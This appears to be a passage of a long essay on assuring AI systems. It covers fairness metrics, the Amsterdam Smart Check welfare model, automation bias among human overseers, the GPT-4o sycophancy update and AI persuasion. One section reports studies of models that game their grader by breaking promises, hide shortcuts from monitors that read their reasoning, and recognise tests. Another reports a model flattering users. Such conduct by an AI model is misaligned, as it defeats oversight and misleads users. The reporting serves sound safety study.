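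Guarding also depends on knowing what to forbid. The boundary of an airspace is easy to check. A bank could add a guard that stops its credit model from lending too much, but no guard can tell whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers can probe some systems for bias by running them on slightly different inputs, which may reveal inconsistent treatment. They still end by urging developers to give up on alignment, the attempt to make a model's aims match what people intend. Their own argument doesn't support going quite so far, because they expect that when a system relies mostly on a language model, its checkers will need AI too, and somebody must then justify confidence in the checkers.

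Khlaaf also starts from the whole system, but because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt people. Alignment is therefore a requirement, not a substitute for safety. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. It could pass a test of that requirement while running a cyclist off the road, so it also needs a safety requirement that it not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply.

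Khlaaf's main proposal is to define the conditions of use for every AI system, as carmakers do with operational design domains. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular design of aircraft, never "vehicles" in general. For each use, the team would list the people involved, the groups at risk of discrimination, the routes by which harm could arise and the assets to protect, then look for hazards in combinations of these. One of Khlaaf's sample entries is a skin cancer classifier that doctors use on patients with darker skin, although its training data included too few examples of such skin. Engineers can thus use an established method to find a discriminatory hazard and rate its severity. But a risk rating also needs evidence of how likely the harm is, and Khlaaf regards estimating that likelihood for a learned system as an open problem.

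Shaw sees less of a contrast with ordinary software, because engineers rarely proved that correct either. They mostly worked on it until it was good enough for its purpose. Shaw agrees that the statistical basis of machine learning can't support the firm guarantees that safety engineers need, and proposes recording each piece of evidence as a property, a value, a level of confidence and a source. For response time, the entries might be a requirement of at most 10 milliseconds 90% of the time, a benchmark of 8 ± 2 milliseconds with high confidence, and observations in use of 9 ± 5 milliseconds with low confidence. Entries for learned components would be listed alongside those for conventional components.

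This level of confidence would suit a tool that suggests film titles, or one whose mistakes a person will notice and correct. Shaw wants the required confidence to rise as failures become more serious and people supervise the system less. A careful record can show that confidence is too low for a braking system, but the record can't increase that confidence.

### When the test shapes the behaviour

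Test results support predictions only if a system behaves in use as it did under test. Some training methods, such as reinforcement learning, put this in doubt. An automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, which can differ from what its developers want. As long as the two match, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it has learned to produce.

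Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave the copies coding tasks that gave them an incentive to break an explicit promise in order to finish.

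A version from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points. The copies differed only in what they had learned about the preferences of the grader and other people, so this difference must have caused the gap.

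A version like the late one could pass a long series of honesty tests if it had learned that graders reward honesty. We could then use the formula n/(n + t) to estimate how long it was likely to stay honest under a similar grader, but we would learn little about what it would do elsewhere. These versions were never products, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. But Højmark and colleagues met the same problem in their own research. When they stated the conflicting preferences openly in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the situation as a test and followed the user. They used training to instill the preferences partly to avoid this.

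Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to check it, but training can make that evidence unreliable too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning text. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to a reviewer who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

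Researchers can instead examine the model's internal activity. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where this activity represented the situation as a test, although the model's text never mentioned a test. Such methods are becoming more important because recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

Ordinary software can also behave well only while it is being tested. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions from cars driven on ordinary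 roads, and AI developers can likewise monitor their systems in use. But Volkswagen's software contained instructions that someone had written deliberately, and an inspector with the source code could have found them. The tendency to please the grader developed during training without anyone at OpenAI writing an instruction for it, and researchers had to invent two sets of documents and compare the results to detect it.

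## Is non-discrimination a software requirement like any other?

Most people agree on what a pedestrian detector should do, even if engineers struggle to show that it does so. Most people also agree that software should not discriminate, but they may still want opposite things from the same program. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and a program that satisfies one may have to violate another.

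### Four measures

Suppose a tax office uses a program to choose which returns to audit, and wants to know whether it discriminates between two ethnic groups. Four measures are common:

- Equal selection rates, or statistical parity. The program flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates. Among people whose returns are correct, the program flags the same share of each group (the false positive rate). Among people with serious mistakes in their returns, it misses the same share of each group (the miss rate).
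- Equal predictive value. Of the people the program flags, the same share of each group turn out to have made serious mistakes, so a flag means the same thing whoever receives it.
- Same treatment. The program gives the same answer for two people who differ only in ethnicity or another protected attribute.

A tester can check for same treatment on a single return by running the program, changing the ethnicity and running it again, without knowing whether the return was correct. The other measures describe a population, so a single decision can neither meet nor violate them. To compare selection rates, the office needs hundreds of decisions and a record of each person's ethnicity. To compare error rates and predictive value, it also needs to know whether each return was correct, and it can only estimate the miss rate by auditing some people the program did not flag.

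US employment regulators compare the selection rates of different groups. Under their four-fifths rule, an employer that selects 50% of male applicants should select at least 40% of female applicants. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that a ratio like this cannot explain any one decision, so it is little help to an applicant who wants to know why she was rejected.

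### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a program usually cannot have both equal predictive value and equal error rates. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who really have made serious mistakes. Let PPV be the predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the miss rate. Then, for each group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

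We can derive this by counting. In a group of N people, pN have made mistakes on their returns, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people with correct returns gives the false positive rate.

Now suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the program has a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both. In group A, 50% of people have made serious mistakes. The program catches 400 of these 500 people and wrongly flags another 100, which is 20% of the 500 whose returns are correct. In group B, only 20% have made serious mistakes. The program catches 160 of these 200 people and wrongly flags another 40, which is 5% of the 800 whose returns are correct. Someone with a correct return is four times as likely to face an audit in group A as in group B.

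The office could equalise the false positive rates, but only by sacrificing something else. If it raised group B's rate to 20% and kept the miss rate the same, it would audit another 120 people with correct returns, and only half of the program's flags in that group would be correct. If it lowered group A's rate to 5% and kept the predictive value the same, the program would miss 80% of that group's serious mistakes. Apart from trivial cases, such as a program that flags nobody, the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program produces no false positives.

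This conflict became public in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that a high score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. Because the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a score that predicted reoffending equally well for both groups had to have different error rates for each.

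### Is this an ordinary trade-off?

Somebody has to choose a measure, and in doing so the tax office is choosing between different people's interests. Engineers may say that they make trade-offs every day. A faster computer costs more, and a more sensitive smoke alarm goes off more often when someone burns the toast. But the same client usually gets the benefit and bears the drawback, and can decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. If the tax office equalises false alarms by auditing more honest people in group B, those people face extra audits and gain nothing from the equality.

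Engineers sometimes have to divide burdens between people. If a traffic light gives drivers a longer green phase, pedestrians wait longer. But drivers and pedestrians can measure their waits in seconds and agree on the figures, even if they disagree about the right balance. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides had correct figures but disagreed about what fairness meant.

Older requirements can be ambiguous in this way too. Flying compares better with driving if we count deaths per mile rather than per journey, because flights are long and most of the danger comes at take-off and landing. Regulators and industries have settled on conventions for most such questions in safety. Fairness has no general convention, and the right choice may depend on the use. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit employment or university admissions but are hard to justify for predicting crime. Choosing a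 fairness measure therefore differs from ordinary trade-offs in degree, but by enough that a developer who simply picks one is making a policy decision.

### Testing software for discrimination

Software engineers began to treat discrimination as something to test for in its own right with *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017). The paper points out that a program can discriminate even when it selects the same share of each group. Suppose a bank's program lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The selection rates are equal, but savings help only the green applicants. Galhotra and colleagues therefore built Themis, a tool that compares selection rates and also uses a form of metamorphic testing to measure causal discrimination, the share of inputs for which changing only a protected attribute changes the program's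 output.

Researchers tested 20 versions of eight programs that made financial predictions, including 12 that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. One of these, trained not to discriminate by gender, selected men and women at rates that differed by only 0.52 percentage points. But changing a person's gender alone reversed its prediction for 11.27% of people, and changing race alone reversed it for 38.4%. When the testers could change gender, race and marital status together, they could reverse it for 77.2%.

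Causal testing has the opposite weakness. If a program never receives a person's race, changing the race cannot affect the answer, so the program gets a perfect score even if it uses postcodes that closely track race. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which in 2016 used software to choose which parts of US cities would get free same-day delivery. The software did not use race but left out neighbourhoods where most residents were minorities, and Amazon reversed the policy within days of protests. Testers need group measures and a realistic sample of customers to find this kind of problem before release.

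Testing language models is harder because their answers are free text. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairness equivalent for each field of an ordinary test case in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an international standard for software testing. The preconditions become the conversation so far, and the test data become pairs of prompts that mention different social groups. The expected result becomes a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1 between the two answers.

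The match is neat, but the test result depends heavily on how the tester measures similarity. On one measure, GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, failed 75% of 10,858 tests. On another, its failure rate never exceeded about 6%. Parziale and colleagues adopted the measure that reported the most failures, reasoning that it was the most sensitive. The most sensitive measure is not necessarily the best, because some of those failures may be harmless differences in wording.

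Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, avoid this problem by testing decisions. They gave four language models job applications, loan applications and medical cases, and changed only the name, to suggest a man or a woman who was white, black or Hispanic. Because a model may score the same case differently each time, they had to separate the effect of the name from chance. In an earlier draft, they compared the spread of scores across the six groups with the difference between two runs of the same case. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers tend to be further apart than two random numbers, so a model with no bias would have produced a ratio of about 2.25.

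Using the corrected method, Morla and colleagues analysed 7,909 decisions and found only a small consistent effect in hiring, where names suggesting white men received the lowest scores. They warn that names also suggest social class, so the effect may not be due to race or gender alone. Testers can expose unequal treatment in an ordinary program with one pair of runs, but they need many runs to expose it in a language model.

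Discrimination testing was already established practice in one industry, lending. The US has banned discrimination in lending since the 1970s, and *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, describes lenders' programmes as the longest-running algorithmic fairness programmes. This is good evidence that engineers can make non-discrimination a routine requirement, although lenders were under legal pressure to do so.

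### What the law forbids

European law defines two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic (Deman, 2026, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student working paper). This resembles the same-treatment measure. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, which resembles unequal selection rates. Such a disadvantage is lawful if the organisation can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means (*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, 2025).

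No fairness measure includes that test, so according to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a court may find that a system discriminates even though it scores well on such a measure, or accept a system that puts one group at a disadvantage. US law has a similar pair of concepts, disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) criticises computer scientists for reducing disparate treatment to the use of a protected variable. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) explains that US law can treat a decision as discriminatory even if it rests on an accurate prediction, because the decision-maker may have a duty to make adjustments or offer alternatives.

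Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, trace the gap to a deliberate choice by European legislators. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what counts as harm and how large a difference is too large, and they rarely use statistics. Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, but they warn that when software makes the decisions, developers can pick whichever measure makes their system look best. Victims may also never suspect discrimination, because they cannot see how the program treated other people.

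Their remedy is a standard piece of evidence, conditional demographic disparity, which judges would then interpret. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among applicants who are alike in some relevant way. Suppose an employer accepts 10% of applicants for office jobs and 50% for warehouse jobs, regardless of sex. If 400 women and 100 men apply for office jobs, and 100 women and 400 men apply for warehouse jobs, the employer accepts 18% of the women and 42% of the men. Women make up 59% of those rejected and 30% of those accepted. But within each kind of job, women make up the same share of those rejected as of those accepted, so the disparity disappears.

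Whether this clears the employer depends on why so few women applied for warehouse work. If recruiters had steered women towards office jobs, comparing people within each job would hide the discrimination. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) therefore treats the choice of what to hold constant as a value judgement that plays much the same role as justification does in law.

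### Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that few outsiders have been able to evaluate the AI systems that public bodies use on real people. Amsterdam, however, gave journalists several versions of its welfare model and ran their tests on its own data. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw describe the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the technical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

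The city began to design Smart Check in 2019, the year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Amsterdam, a caseworker read each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and be right more often.

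Smart Check's developers took nearly every precaution that experts on responsible AI recommend. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age. The developers also tried to avoid stand-ins for those traits, such as postcodes. The city assessed the likely effects on data protection and human rights. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The model could only recommend an investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would check the recommendation, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the application. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too readily.

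The city chose its own measure of fairness, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in their group. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In 2022 they ran the model on about a year of past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and had experts check the people it flagged. By the city's measure, applicants without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

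Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share wrongly flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

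Someone who cared only about how reliable a flag was would have concluded that the model discriminated against Dutch people. Chouldechova's identity explains this by the difference in base rates between the groups. The figures imply that investigators had labelled about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data, and 60% of the others, as worth investigating. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with migrants, their judgements created part of the gap in base rates, and no measure that treats the labels as true would reveal this.

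The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had made significant errors, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. They did the reverse among people whose applications had been in order. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

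In the 2023 pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 new applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at picking out the applications that needed investigation. The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve it. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would stop, and later said it would have been hard to defend such a biased model. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

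Some critics had opposed the project throughout. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about it in autumn 2021. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input". But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

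Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the correction itself. He argued that treating migrants equally overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district, and that each smaller group would be harder to check. Galhotra and colleagues had found the same pattern in programs designed to be fair.

### Which steps would engineers have taken anyway?

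Conventional assurance would have required much of this. Testing a system on past cases, comparing it with the process it would replace, letting staff overrule it and starting with a limited pilot are normal ways to validate critical software. Engineers might even have been stricter about the data. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks this mismatch left the threshold for flagging someone too low. That would explain why the model flagged so many people, though the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. A review of the training data could have raised the question of the threshold before the pilot.

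The gap may have been partly chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 112 of the men and 137 of the women, which is 22% more. Even if the model treated the sexes identically in the long run, a gap at least that large would appear in about one pilot in 12. To estimate the gap to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the city would have needed about 2,450 people of each sex, and the same number in each smaller group de Zwart was worried about. An assurance case would have exposed this weakness, because the city would have had to state in advance how large a gap it would accept and how much evidence it would need to show that the model met that limit.

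It is less likely that engineers would have counted wrongful flags by nationality in the first place. The standard quality models did not include fairness when the project began. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Both may also have neglected ordinary assurance, so their omissions are weak evidence of what a careful safety engineer would have done. After the childcare scandal, a competent hazard analysis in the Netherlands would surely have listed discrimination as a loss. The scandal may therefore have contributed as much to Amsterdam's caution as any published principle did.

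The Participation Council's objection is harder to address under either approach. Under both, developers consult the people a system will affect. The council's advice improved the requirements, but its main point was that the city should not build the system, and neither approach covers how a city should respond to that. Offering more safeguards might not have helped, since the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that even a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in such systems.

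### After someone has chosen the measure

As with the dental practice's telephone assistant, engineers can reply that once someone has chosen the requirement, the rest is ordinary verification. If the city limits the gap in wrongful flags between men and women to two percentage points, a tester needs statistics to check it but doesn't need a theory of justice. Parziale and colleagues' match between fairness tests and ordinary test cases supports this view. So does a Dutch technical agreement on fair profiling, which works as a 65-page checklist. According to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), officials using the agreement are asked to define an algorithm's purpose, examine its data and say which results of a bias test would be acceptable. European standards bodies are also writing standards on bias.

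The reply is right about verification, but whether a model is found to be biased, and against whom, can depend on the measure chosen. The original Smart Check model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the measure the city chose, and against Dutch applicants by one it rejected. Engineers could have verified either requirement equally rigorously, but the two would have required opposite corrections to the model. Engineers can explain the consequences of each choice, as Chouldechova did, but a council, legislature or court has more right to make it. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, complained that the council had been informed about the project rather than asked to vote on it, and that questions such as "What is bias?" were political and couldn't be settled with a checkbox.

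Non-discrimination is a new property under the four tests when the middle baseline is used. It also requires some new evidence, because testers need to know people's ethnicity or nationality even though the program must judge them without that information. The Amsterdam project shows that the requirement can change decisions, since its developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. However, a model that flagged more people without finding more errors should also have failed ordinary validation.

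Non-discrimination is not a requirement specific to AI. In the 1980s, a British medical school's admissions software reproduced the discrimination of its human selectors, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers. It has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but has postponed it several times.

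## Can human autonomy be engineered and tested?

Amsterdam's Smart Check could only recommend an investigation, and an employee had to check each recommendation before anyone acted on it. Many AI policies call for arrangements like this to protect human autonomy. But the word covers three different demands:

- Control. A person can stop the system or overrule it.
- Judgement. That person understands enough, and pays enough attention, to know when to do so.
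- Independence. The system does not secretly steer people's choices or weaken their ability to make them.

Control and judgement matter most for people who supervise a system, such as Amsterdam's caseworkers, while independence matters for everyone who uses one, including a person alone with a chatbot. The EU guidelines put all three under "human agency and oversight", but engineers have far more experience with some than with others.

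### Old lessons about supervising machines

Human factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, were designing emergency stops and control panels long before the quality model for AI included user controllability and intervenability. ISO 9241, a family of usability standards, has listed controllability as a principle for interactive systems since the 1990s.

These engineers also learned that a working stop button is not enough. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators the parts that were too hard to automate. The operators get little practice at running the plant by hand, yet they must take over when something has gone wrong. Until then they must watch a system that nearly always works, and people cannot do that attentively for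 much more than half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver who could have braked at any moment, but US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had given the driver the ability to take control without ensuring that the driver would watch the road and judge when to brake.

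Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little) and abuse (imposing it without regard for the people affected), as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains. Misuse produces two kinds of error, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. A train driver who opens the doors because a screen wrongly shows a platform makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks smoke in a carriage because no alarm has sounded makes an error of omission. Researchers call the tendency behind both automation bias, and *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the first descriptions of it to aviation.

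Control and judgement are therefore old requirements, at least for teams that analyse hazards on the broad baseline. It is less clear that anyone can meet the requirement for judgement when the machine advises on a diagnosis or a loan.

### Do overseers catch errors?

Researchers can test human autonomy by giving professionals AI advice that the researchers know is wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), more than 1,300 Greek teachers marked student work that already carried a score of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that an AI system had given the score and others that a colleague had. In one version the work deserved an 8, and a checklist showed the teachers which parts were right. Teachers who thought the score came from an AI corrected it less, and their final marks were 22% further from the right one than those of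 teachers who thought it came from a colleague.

*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers considered AI less fair and less competent than a colleague. Yet the AI label made no difference when the work deserved only a 2. An organisation therefore can't assume that sceptical staff will be vigilant.

Training people to use AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose suggestions were all correct scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. Those who were given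 wrong suggestions in three cases scored 73.3%, and after statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell how well the doctors would have done alone.

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital would soon stop using a real product that made so many errors, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that rarer errors might be even harder to catch.

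Figures like these can undermine an assurance case that relies on a human reviewer to catch the system's errors. Suppose an AI system misreads 100 mammograms, and an inexperienced radiologist working alone would misread one in five. If their mistakes were independent, the radiologist would fail to catch 20 of the AI's errors. At the rate Dratsch and colleagues measured, the radiologist would fail to catch about 80.

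Human review does not reliably prevent discrimination either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

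Some overseers are more selective than others about which AI advice they follow. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw, even though on average they trusted these less than correct ones. It contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice and mostly trusted their own judgment. They were classifying images in their own specialty, which may explain much of the difference.

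The design of the task also affects how well people catch an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors used suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so the doctors supervised one AI better partly because they had ratings from others. A hospital that used this method would also need evidence that those three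 models rate suggestions reliably.

### Testing the overseer

Some critics think the law should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard until someone shows that it works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment that gives reason to doubt that it does. Ben Green and Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

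In 2022 Green argued that most people cannot oversee government algorithms in the way that policies require. Green also argued that these policies still make it easier for agencies to adopt poor algorithms, because somebody appears to be in charge, and that this person takes the blame when things go wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

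Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepts that overseers are unreliable but thinks institutions can compensate, as democracies do for fallible officials, for example by limiting overseers' terms or having several people decide together. An article in The Parliament Magazine points out that oversight sometimes succeeds, as when child welfare workers corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and argues that the EU's AI Act should require oversight to be tested. In the writers' own experiment, participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice, which supports testing over instruction.

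These replies do not rebut Green's demand for evidence. That demand should be familiar to assurance engineers, because the overseer is part of the system and the assurance case makes a claim about how well the overseer performs. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a doctor's initial decision, the AI's result and the doctor's final decision, then counting how often the doctor's decision changed for the worse as well as for the better.

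Tests of human oversight need to count both the errors an overseer corrects and the correct answers the overseer overturns. Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and its overseer corrects 25 of them but also overturns 38 of the 950 correct answers. Mistakes rise from 50 to 63, but a report that mentioned only the 25 corrections would make the oversight look successful.

Such a test uses ordinary methods. The principle of human oversight may still change what organisations do, because, as Megalokonomou told Dolan, people tend to assume oversight works rather than test it.

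### The flattering update

Independence is harder to test, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

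The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It did well on automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version, and they seemed to like it. Some experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

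The training had probably contributed to the problem. Among other changes, OpenAI had started rewarding the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. The company thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. After the withdrawal, it added a sycophancy evaluation to the release process and promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

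Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, and in many ways this was an ordinary engineering failure. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so it had a requirement but no test for it. Unusually, one of the standard sources of evidence was misleading. ISO 9241 defines usability in terms of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and testers normally count users' approval in a product's favour, but here it was a symptom of the fault.

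### How far can a chatbot change people's minds?

Flattery is only one way to influence someone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional and competitive persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They moved participants' ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved ratings by 4.6 points more.

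Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that someone had lied to them barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

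In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by 21p. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

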